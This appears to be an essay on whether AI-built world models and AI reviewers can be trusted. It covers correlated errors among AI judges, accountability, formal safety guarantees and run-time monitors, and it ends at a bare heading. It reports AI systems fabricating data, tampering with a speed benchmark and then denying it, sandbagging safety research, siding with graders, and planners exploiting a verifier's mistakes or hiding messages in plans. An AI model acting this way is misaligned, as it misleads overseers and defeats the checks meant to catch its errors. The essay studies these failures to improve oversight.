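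This tests whether the authors understand the paper, and only indirectly whether the paper is right. Someone can give a fluent talk about a false theorem. Conversely, mathematicians had good reason to accept Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release in November 2026, but they have barely begun to understand it. The committee's choice makes sense for a conference, which is partly meant to help people learn from one another. But users of a world model need it to be accurate, even if the person presenting it is a bad speaker. Still, a builder who can't explain a model probably can't say where it will fail either, so a similar test would be worth having.

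Submissions to STOC rose despite the limit of five papers per author, which doesn't restrict the number of authors. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, and in November STOC listed 1,665. Some of those may since have dropped out, because a paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn.

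Other conferences are also growing quickly. STOC reports that submissions to ICLR rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. At about four reviews per paper, as in 2026, ICLR would need about 240,000 reviews. It is hard to see how reviewers could write that many without a lot of help from AI.

Universities have a similar problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes the old complaint that "Deans can't read but they can count", and notes that a department learns even less from counting papers now that AI can help write them. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

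Fortnow thinks departments could reasonably follow this, and wonders why it took AI to make the field value quality over quantity. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, points out that the main German and Dutch research funders already judge applicants on a few selected papers, as do many European hiring committees.

Fortnow doubts that disclosure will help much. Authors may describe their use of AI honestly now, but once their jobs depend on these descriptions, they will word them more carefully and perhaps misleadingly. The same could happen to STOC's required disclosures. A live conversation is harder to prepare for, but a committee that can talk with a few dozen candidates can't hold a conversation about each of 1,665 papers.

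### Which checks still work

Peer review of the finished paper has lost much of its value. It was already weak, as psychologists found, but a well-organised paper with tidy statistics used to show that somebody had put work into it. AI can now produce one without doing any experiments, and AI reviewers have accepted such papers even after noticing something was wrong.

Calculations are now easy enough to repeat routinely. Auditing how researchers reached a result could also become much easier, provided journals require the logs and code. Neither check depends on how persuasive the prose is, which is probably why both have held up better than checks that do.

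It is too early to judge the STOC rules because the committee will not announce its decisions until February 2027. There is also little evidence yet on the checks that helped physics and biology most. Reviewers scored the AI Scientist's workshop paper without requiring it to predict a measurement that someone else then made, or requiring an independent laboratory to repeat its results.

AI reviewers themselves are easier to test. Before relying on them to approve a world model, its builders could give them a mix of sound models and models with known faults, and count how many of each they approve. Jiang and colleagues ran much the same test on papers, and their best detector, o3, was right only two-thirds of the time.

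## What the checks depend on, and what AI authorship changes

Five conditions make a check worth having: the checkers make different mistakes from one another, results are tested against the world or checked by a proof kernel, somebody gains by finding faults, checking keeps pace with production, and somebody is accountable for the result. Comparing the six cases on these conditions is more useful than comparing their procedures, because no single procedure explains why people were right to believe the sound results. Mathematicians had no experiments to repeat, and psychologists had peer review throughout the decades when they published findings that didn't replicate.

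| Case | Checkers err independently | Results meet the world or a proof kernel | Someone gains by finding faults | Checking keeps pace | Someone answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | Mostly; two detectors, some shared software | Yes | Yes; rival collaborations | Yes | Yes; thousands of named authors |
| Climate models | Partly; many share code | Yes, but forecasts take decades | Yes; outside sceptics as well as colleagues | Not for long forecasts | Yes; the modelling centres |
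| Psychology before its reforms | No; shared habits of analysis | Weakly; flexible analysis could rescue most hypotheses | Rarely; journals seldom printed failed replications | No | Yes; named authors |
| Computer-checked proofs | Mostly; several checkers, one logic | Yes | Yes, but the kernel makes this less important | Yes | For the statement, but nobody has read every step |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes; many separate laboratories | Yes | Yes; competing teams | Yes, for single proteins | Yes; its developers and the contest's assessors |
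| AI papers with AI reviewers | No; similar models | Seldom | Not by default | Only if reviews are superficial | Only where a person signs |

These are rough judgements, but they suggest that strength in one column can make up for weakness in another. A proof hardly needs a rival looking for mistakes once a proof assistant's kernel has accepted it, and climate scientists can use evidence from ancient climates to partly make up for forecasts that take a long time to test. A name on the paper seems to be the weakest safeguard by itself. The psychologist Diederik Stapel published invented data under his own name for years.

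### Five critics with the same blind spot

Suppose five critics examine a world model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. If they err independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose that a quarter of each critic's misses comes from one blind spot that all of them have. Then 5% of the time nobody can see the flaw. The rest of the time, each critic misses it with a probability of 15.8%, which keeps the individual rate at 20%. For *n* critics,

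P(all miss the flaw) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158ⁿ

| Number of critics | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

Testing the critics one at a time would not reveal the problem, since each catches 80% of flaws in either case. After the third critic, adding more of the same kind barely reduces the risk. But adding one critic without the blind spot, who also misses 20% of flaws, would cut the risk from 5% to 1%.

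### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions give. The Airbus A310 used a simpler arrangement to control parts of its wings, with two programs and a backup procedure in case they disagreed. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

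Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to think was correct.

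Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from each other, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, forming an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes.

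Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. If the second is right, that is bad news for anyone building a world model, because the errors that survive testing would be the ones that different builders are most likely to share.

The experiment involved one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It showed that people can't calculate the benefit of extra versions by assuming independence, not that extra versions are useless. Advocates of the method attacked the study anyway, and the two researchers complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical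 Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could establish independence for software that must almost never fail.

Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of the same thing. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that AI has made code so cheap that programmers are experimenting with N-version programming again. A project could likewise afford ten AI-written world models instead of one, and would then have to find out how much evidence their agreement gave that they were correct.

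### How much a panel of AI judges is worth

Researchers have measured shared errors among language models by having several of them judge the same items. They often express the result as an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If *ρ* is 0, the judges err independently and the panel is equivalent to *n* independent judges. If *ρ* is 0.4, even an infinitely large panel is equivalent to only 2.5.

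Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Having them reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

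Some of Kohli's models are now old, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of answers and asked which was better. On one benchmark, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different companies were about as closely correlated as those from the same company.

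| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 small open models, with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 6 leading models and 5 small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In the last row, the small models' errors were almost unrelated to the leading models' errors, which could make small models useful critics, but they also make many more mistakes. A weaker critic is apparently more useful when the strong ones are often wrong. On the benchmark where the three leading models did best, they got 93.3% right by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a second benchmark, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

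*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for panels, from a project that labels data about products sold online. Its 21 configurations of AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's study, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. Choosing models from different families also helped more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

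All of these tasks involve short judgements with known answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI critics miss the same flaw in a large scientific model, and the rate could be higher or lower than on these tasks. People share errors too, as when the ten groups of physicists agreed on a five-quark particle. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were worth roughly twice as many independent judges as the AI panel, but the comparison is rough because the same pool of people supplied the correct answers.

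Human critics may also become less independent if they all use the same AI. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that methods become less diverse when many research groups consult the same models. If two experts each ask the same model whether the virology looks right, their opinions are only partly independent.

### Who holds the answers

The second condition, contact with the world or a kernel, is least affected by AI authorship. A protein has the same shape whether a biologist or a neural network predicts it. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, explains this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how people discover an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, but that didn't count against the structure once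 there was evidence for it. Similarly, mathematicians have proved patterns in the mathematics of knots that neural networks suggested for reasons nobody could follow.

But it matters a great deal who controls the test. AlphaFold's developers could not see the protein structures against which their predictions would be scored. The AI Scientist ran its own experiments, and it sometimes invented a dataset and reported a near-perfect result. So an AI system that builds a world model may propose tests of it, but someone else should choose among them, keep the answers hidden from the system, and report the results.

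### A reason to find fault

Scientists in rival groups look for each other's mistakes partly because they gain by finding them. An AI critic has no career, so whether it looks for mistakes depends on its training or instructions, and on how people use its criticism.

The philosopher Helen Longino treated good criticism as a feature of communities in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and later work. Individual scientists can't see all the assumptions behind their own reasoning, so they need critics who don't share them. Longino set out four norms that a community must meet for this to work:

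- It has recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Its members respond to criticism, and over time change their views because of it.
- Authors and critics share some public standards, so that an objection can be relevant.
- Intellectual authority is roughly equal. Competence may count, but a view shouldn't win because its supporters have more power.

AI reviewers can easily meet the first norm, and many of the standards can be written into their instructions. These reviewers have done badly on the second norm. When three OpenAI models reviewed fabricated papers, they often noticed something wrong but still recommended acceptance. The fourth norm would be a serious problem for a world model. If one company's AI system builds the model and copies of the same system review it, the number of favourable reviews depends mainly on how many copies someone paid to run.

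A company could give an AI critic a substitute for ambition by rewarding it in training whenever it found a real fault. This might work very well, but only if whoever gives the reward can tell real faults from ones that merely sound plausible. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring behaviour, affects whom the model tries to please. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

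Released models also get safety training, so the study doesn't show how strongly they behave this way. It does suggest that a critic trained like this will produce whatever its grader rewards, so one graded on the number of objections will raise many, including false ones. Mo cites a 2025 test by the evaluator METR in which o3, asked to make a program faster, tampered with the software that measured the program's speed. Asked ten times whether the user had intended this, o3 answered no every time.

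A critic may also hold back. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. If a critic might do that, its failure to find faults in a world model is weak evidence that there are none.

### Checking at the speed of writing

AI seems to be producing ideas faster than scientists can test them. In a September 2026 survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

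Mo expects the gap to become enormous. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that continues for five years and people's capacity to check stays the same, Mo calculates that the gap could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000. This calculation is too simple, because a longer task isn't the same as more output, and people already use AI for checking. Mathematicians accepted 17 million lines of proof within a day. Checking falls behind where it requires a laboratory, a long wait or an expert's close attention, and checking a world model would require a lot of all three.

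One proposal, from Ma, is to make papers easier to check by publishing each with a "blueprint" that links every claim to its evidence. Ma argues that an author knows how the claims, evidence and assumptions fit together but turns all of this into prose, so every reader who wants to check the argument has to work it out again. If recording the structure takes an author 20 hours and saves 30 readers two hours each, the community saves 40 hours overall.

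Nobody has tested whether blueprints make checking faster. Ma also admits that AI could produce a convincing false blueprint as easily as a convincing false paper, and that a badly drawn one can hide the hardest step in a single box. But blueprints may make more economic sense for a world model than for a journal, because journal authors do the extra work for strangers, whereas the organisation that pays people to build a world model also pays them to check it.

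Mo suggests dividing the work by risk. Software would check everything for consistency, people would inspect random samples and anything the software flagged, and experts would fully review the claims that matter most. Sampling is an efficient way to measure overall quality. If 1% of a model's parts are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty part. Sampling is much worse at finding one particular fault, and a single fault in the wrong place could invalidate a safety guarantee. The experts would therefore need to know in advance which parts the guarantee depends on.

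### Someone to answer for the result

Hardwig argued that scientists depend on one another's honesty as well as their procedures. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, builds on this to argue that AI breaks something science needs. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Scientists depend on work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. They can manage this dependence only by trusting colleagues, and trust makes sense only towards agents whom others can hold responsible.
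3. Instruments used to fit this picture. A biologist might not understand a microscope, but somebody did, and could answer for it.
4. Many AI systems are opaque to everyone, including their developers, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how they reach a result.
5. Scientists can therefore only rely on such systems, and their networks of trust have a gap.

Koskinen illustrates the gap with a small, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch is in a scene, the classifier labels it a toaster, almost regardless of what else is there. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster but might miss a subtler mistake, and nobody understands the classifier well enough to say what mistakes to expect.

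The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek dispute the second step. They argue that scientists may use an opaque process if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from tests against data, checks that small changes don't upset the results, the method's past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do but objects that it leaves out responsibility. The objection seems fair to the theory but weak as a criticism of the practice. Biologists rely on AlphaFold 2 for this kind of reason, and they would seem to gain little if somebody could also be blamed for each of its internal calculations.

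Another way to close the gap is to treat a scientist and an AI system as one extended agent, with the human responsible for the whole. Some philosophers who accept such agents require the person to be able to notice when the machine goes wrong, which a user of an opaque system often can't do. Andy Clark drops that requirement because people use their own memories without monitoring how they work. Koskinen replies that science doesn't accept an unsupported memory as a justification. Historians look for documents because they know recollections are unreliable, and a scientific claim needs public reasons that others can examine. This is a good reply to Clark, but it supports testing the AI system's output more than understanding how the system works internally.

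Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that science ever needed trust. In Machery's terms, which differ a little from Koskinen's, trusting a colleague means assuming that their reports rest on good reasons. Relying on them means assuming only that they can give good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager relies in this way on hitters who miss more often than they hit. Such reliance is justified if there is real evidence of competence and good intentions. Machery mentions a senior scientist who stopped looking at a junior colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later learned that the colleague had made the data up. Machery thinks the scientist should keep collaborating, but on the basis of better evidence.

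Machery's account is about people, and it fits AI less well than it first appears to. A safety team can measure whether an AI system is competent, but it is harder to tell whether the system is trying to give good reasons, because it might be trying to satisfy its grader instead. The team could drop this second requirement and treat the system like a thermometer, which doesn't try to do anything. But the team would then need test results from conditions like those in which it will use the system, and it won't have them for rare disasters.

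People can take responsibility for how they tested an opaque system, even if they can't answer for every step inside it. That would give them a reason to test it properly and give outsiders something to examine. In *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, Elinor Clark notes that nobody could assess thousands of scientists one by one, and that a group's performance is often more than the sum of its members'. For example, an overcautious member may improve a group. Clark suggests looking at how a group is organised as well as who is in it. For a team of people and AI systems, an outsider could ask who can see the logs, whether anyone can block a release, and what happened the last time someone tried to block one.

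### Whether AI checking AI ever ends

Mo objects more generally to using AI as a checker. If AI-written science has to be verified before people can trust it, so does AI-written verification. Mo concludes that "the recursion bottoms out at human judgment".

A check can end in something other than human judgement. The check on the Riemann hypothesis ended in proof kernels, and AlphaFold 2's ended in measurements of real proteins, so no person had to judge the 17 million lines or the neural network. People still had to decide whether the formal statement was the right one and whether the contest measured something useful, but those questions were small enough for people to answer well. Such judgement still matters. For example, only experts could see that OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem was slightly too weak.

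Human judgement isn't a very secure place to stop checking. Mathematicians took forty years to notice a false step in the classification of finite simple groups. Human reviewers would also need checking, and so would the people who checked them. Scientists manage without completing this chain by comparing several fallible checks and tracking how often each has been wrong. People can do the same with AI checkers by planting known faults and counting how many each checker finds.

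Mo's strongest point is that some failures may systematically escape such tests. A model that can tell planted faults from real ones could find the planted ones and ignore the real ones, so a good record would be little evidence that it catches real faults. Measurements and kernels don't have this weakness, since a model's arguments can't change how far a car takes to stop on a wet road. But for a claim that no kernel can settle and nobody can safely test, such as how likely a new pathogen is to cause a pandemic, Mo is right that people will have to judge the argument themselves.

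### Reforming the institutions

Jimenez and colleagues, some of whom build an AI research system called Denario, think AI can expand science's capacity for checking as well as for producing hypotheses, provided that scientific institutions change. Among other things, they discuss these reforms:

- Papers would come with a machine-readable record of how AI contributed, and with code that others can rerun.
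- Software would check citations, statistics, data and code, leaving human referees to judge the ideas.
- Funders would pay for unusual methods, independent reimplementations, and replications by people trying to prove a result wrong.
- A person would have to authorise any physical experiment or irreversible action that an AI system starts.
- Only people could be authors, because only they can answer for the work.

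The third reform is probably the most valuable, because it would give critics both a motive and different methods. It is also the one funders are least used to supporting. Jimenez and colleagues say that few funders track how diverse their projects' methods are, and that many incentives reward using similar methods. They admit that disclosing the use of AI is currently voluntary and impossible to police, and that nobody yet knows how trustworthy the automated checks will be.

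Mo would go further and have research tools record every prompt, output and model version automatically, so that the record doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But storage is expensive, researchers may avoid speculative work if others can inspect every false start, and poorer institutions may not be able to keep such records.

Institutions have changed before, but slowly. The first modern scientific journal appeared in 1665, and Nature made outside refereeing compulsory only in 1973. Psychologists took about fifty years to act on the warnings about small samples. A project to build a world model could move much faster than science, because whoever pays for the model can demand the full logs from the start, hire a second team to search for flaws in the model, and refuse to use it until that team has finished.

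## From an accepted theory to a safety guarantee

A world model that passed every check described so far would deserve as much confidence as a good scientific theory. Advocates want it to meet the higher standard that engineers apply to aircraft and nuclear plants. Scientists seldom need a theory to be that dependable. They can publish, teach and build on a theory for years while it is still wrong about cases nobody has had reason to check.

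Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, concluded that the risks of running the Large Hadron Collider were larger than the official estimates. They start from the observation that an expert's calculated probability of a disaster holds only if the expert's argument is watertight, and there is always some chance that it isn't. Applied to a safety proof, this gives

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

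Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is one in a million if the world model is right, but the model has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, in which case the chance of harm is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely reduce that risk. Even 99% confidence in a model is a demanding standard, since twelve referees reached only that level of confidence in the proof of the Kepler conjecture after four years.

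### Small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model will sometimes be wrong, and want the guarantee to allow for it. They give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that the verifier has proved safe over *n* steps stays safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 and the plan has 10,000 steps, this is about 37%. If each step lasts a second, the plan covers less than three hours. The proof can't rule out an accident in the other 63% of cases, but 63% isn't the chance of an accident, because many errors in a model do no harm.

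Someone also has to estimate ε. If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, the probability that it passes all *N* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which drops to 5% when *N* reaches about 3 ÷ *p*. The table shows how many trials without a failure are needed to establish each error rate with 95% confidence, and the value of the bound at that rate.

| Error rate per step (ε) | Trials needed, with no failures | Safe over 100 steps | Safe over 10,000 steps | Safe over 1,000,000 steps |
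|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 99% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

Dalrymple and colleagues are less strict about this in one example. They say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once every million miles on average would pass that test 37% of the time.

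Three million trials of an hour each would take 342 years if run one after another. A car company can shorten this by running thousands of cars at once, but a country has only one electricity grid. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that standard statistical methods need impractical amounts of testing for software that people's lives depend on. They found the same problem with methods that extrapolate from the fall in failure rates as engineers fix bugs.

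We have good reason to prefer a readable world model to a black box, because we learn more from each test when we have a good theory of how the system works. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and that gets 120 test questions right. Random tests let us limit the error rate on questions drawn the same way, so Worden's view that we learn nothing about the next question is a bit too strong. But such tests show little about unusual questions, whereas someone who understands how a calculator multiplies can use a few tests to confirm that it works for all numbers.

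Making *n* smaller also improves the bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a period of 100 steps is 99% safe. But if nobody learns anything between periods, a hundred of them in a row bring the figure back to 37%. The main advantage is that each period starts from fresh measurements, so errors have less time to grow, and people can correct the model before renewing the authorisation. The method doesn't help with harm that shows up only after the period has ended.

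### Plans that find the model's mistakes

Unlike nature, an AI system that plans by searching may in effect search for the mistakes in a theory, even if nobody designed it to deceive. It tries many plans, discards those the verifier rejects, and keeps whichever of the rest does best at its task.

Suppose the model wrongly clears one unsafe plan in 10,000. A test on 300 unsafe plans would very probably reveal no errors. But if the AI system searches through 100,000 unsafe plans, about ten will pass, and there is less than one chance in 20,000 that none will. Those ten may also look better than the safe plans, because a plan that ignores a hazard the model misses is often cheaper or faster.

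*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of research on this kind of failure, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is safe to plan with. It describes a hypothetical robot whose model loses track of an obstacle hidden from its sensors. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out the plan leaves too little time to stop.

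Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes limiting an AI system's choice of plans to stop it from hiding a message or a harmful effect in a plan that passes verification. The verifier would require a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the specification, so the system could only give that plan or decline to answer. If that is too strict, the verifier could allow the system a limited amount of choice.

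If a problem had only one acceptable solution, the system couldn't pick out the model's mistakes, but most real problems have many. Asking for the cheapest plan might leave only one, but the system could then end up selecting for mistakes again, because a plan may look cheapest due to an error in the model. A better defence is a model that may overestimate a plan's risk but never underestimates it.

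### Bounds instead of exact predictions

In formal methods, such a model is called a sound overapproximation. It allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't. Ammann's example is a model that puts a system's temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. If a plan is safe in every future the model allows, it is safe in the real one, so no amount of searching will find an unsafe plan that the verifier accepts. But the verifier also rejects some safe plans, and nearly all of them if the bounds are too loose.

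This is Ammann's main answer to Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's own code would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor was defective. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

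Dickson also argues that nobody can model the threats that matter most. To predict whether a new virus will harm people, one would have to simulate years of activity in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. A body simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

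Ammann replies that guaranteeing a virus can't infect people doesn't require predicting how often a patient will cough. It is enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. A screening system would refuse anything that might enter human cells, including some useful gene therapies. Ammann admits that this is too hard for now.

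Ammann is right that safety doesn't require a complete simulation and that a bound doesn't need complete starting data. But somebody still has to show that the bound is true, and Dickson's doubts about that hold up better. Dickson notes that someone could also cause harm by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert DNA directly into a human cell, which a check on how viruses enter cells would miss. The check would also depend on predicting how unfamiliar proteins bind, which is where AlphaFold and its successors are weakest. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a model of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That figure is rhetorical, but microbiology does fall short of what the model would need.

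Steve Omohundro gives a more practical answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much easier to guarantee because the proof needs no model of the human body. The board still has to judge every new sequence by ordinary scientific means.

Dickson is less fair about how much advocates promise, describing them as mostly hoping to prove a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply that the position paper does not rely on this, because the specification can contain probabilities. Ammann distinguishes a proof that something never happens from a proof that its probability is below some limit. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate would become correct with enough computing power. It is not much use to an operator who has to decide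 today, because it may not show how far off the estimate still is.

### What a monitor can catch

Scientists discover many of their mistakes only after publishing them, sometimes decades later. People can't correct the release of a dangerous pathogen in the same way.

The usual engineering answer is a run-time monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and hands over to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. Merely switching the AI off may not be safe, as with a car on a motorway. Ammann describes an arrangement called the black-box simplex architecture, which works as follows:

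1. An advanced controller, possibly a neural network, proposes the next action.
2. The verifier checks whether the system would still be in a recoverable state over at least the next two steps, meaning one from which a cautious backup controller could bring it to safety.
3. If so, the advanced controller carries on.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over while it still can.

The verifier only has to prove, repeatedly, that the system can still return to a safe state, not that the advanced controller will behave well for the next year. Dickson expected any guarantees about the physical world to cover rough approximations over short periods, and considered this a serious limitation. But Ammann is right that short guarantees can be very useful for machinery that has a safe state to return to.

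In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if one really believed there was a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but the proof holds only while its assumptions do, so it makes sense to check them as the system runs.

A more serious difficulty is that people need a world model to work out which states are recoverable. If the same mistake affects both the advanced controller's limits and the backup's, the backup may take over too late. Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by giving the backup a model with weaker assumptions and a smaller set of safety rules. The monitor also has to detect the problem in time. It may detect an overheating motor soon enough, but a new pathogen could spread for weeks before anyone recorded anything unusual.

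### Conditions that AI itself changes

People and markets react to new technology, so a model may stop being accurate once an AI system arrives. Dalrymple and colleagues say we should assume that powerful AI will create situations unlike any in the test data. In their example, drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record a poor guide.

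In reply, Ammann proposes using the approach where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate. Engineers have long done something similar. Worden points out that a steam locomotive is complicated, but because it runs on rails, nobody had to show that it would be safe on a beach.

Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but argue that it is important because powerful general AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, and that securing power, water and transport would leave less for a hostile person or AI to attack. That is a good case for doing the work, but it doesn't show how to make a general-purpose AI system safe, and Ammann doesn't claim to have a complete solution to AI risk.

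Dalrymple and colleagues reply more boldly that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would have to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This seems right, but the model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form no one can read, and people would need one they could check. A system can also do enormous damage without predicting all the consequences of its actions.

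One of Dickson's two further objections was that AI would help with proofs but not with modelling, at least until it was too powerful for the help to matter. Dickson was right about proofs, and AI now writes enormously long ones. Whether it can also produce trustworthy models of bodies or economies remains open.

The other objection was that a customer can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. A hidden back door or a manufacturing fault would make the proof irrelevant. Ammann would attach each proof to its system cryptographically and use tamper-resistant hardware. That could work for new equipment, but Ammann's 2026 thesis still lists the problem as unsolved, which supports Dickson's objection.

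### Balancing a power grid

Ammann recommends the electricity grid as one application. Power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. If supply falls short, their spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value (50 hertz in Europe). If it drops too far, equipment disconnects to prevent damage and customers lose power.

A bound works well here. The frequency can initially fall no faster than

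50 × (largest sudden loss of power) ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

Suppose that, according to the world model, the grid never loses more than 1,000 megawatts at once and its machines always store at least 150,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. After a loss, the frequency falls by at most about 0.17 hertz per second, so it takes at least about three seconds to reach 49.5 hertz. If batteries can replace the missing power within two seconds, the frequency will stay above 49.5 hertz whichever power station fails, so the model doesn't have to predict which one will.

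Engineers can test both claims against records of past faults. Instruments measure the frequency continuously, and if the batteries fail, the backup can cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Operators can usually reconnect them within hours. But a controller designed to minimize cost will tend to run as few spinning machines as the model allows, which keeps the grid close to the limit where an error does the most damage.

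The claim about the largest loss is the weaker of the two. A storm might take out two power stations together, or thousands of solar installations with the same settings might disconnect at once. Attackers might also cause such a loss. Dalrymple notes in ARIA's 2025 interview that critical infrastructure connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet, and suggests protecting them with a formally verified firewall.

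In the 2026 thesis, Ammann says that if a neural network runs the grid, a direct proof that it keeps the grid stable may be out of reach. AI could instead find a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that always decreases as the grid returns to normal. A marble in a bowl keeps losing energy until it settles at the bottom, so nobody has to trace its path to know where it will end up. Checking a Lyapunov function is much easier than finding one.

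### Predicting what a message will do to people

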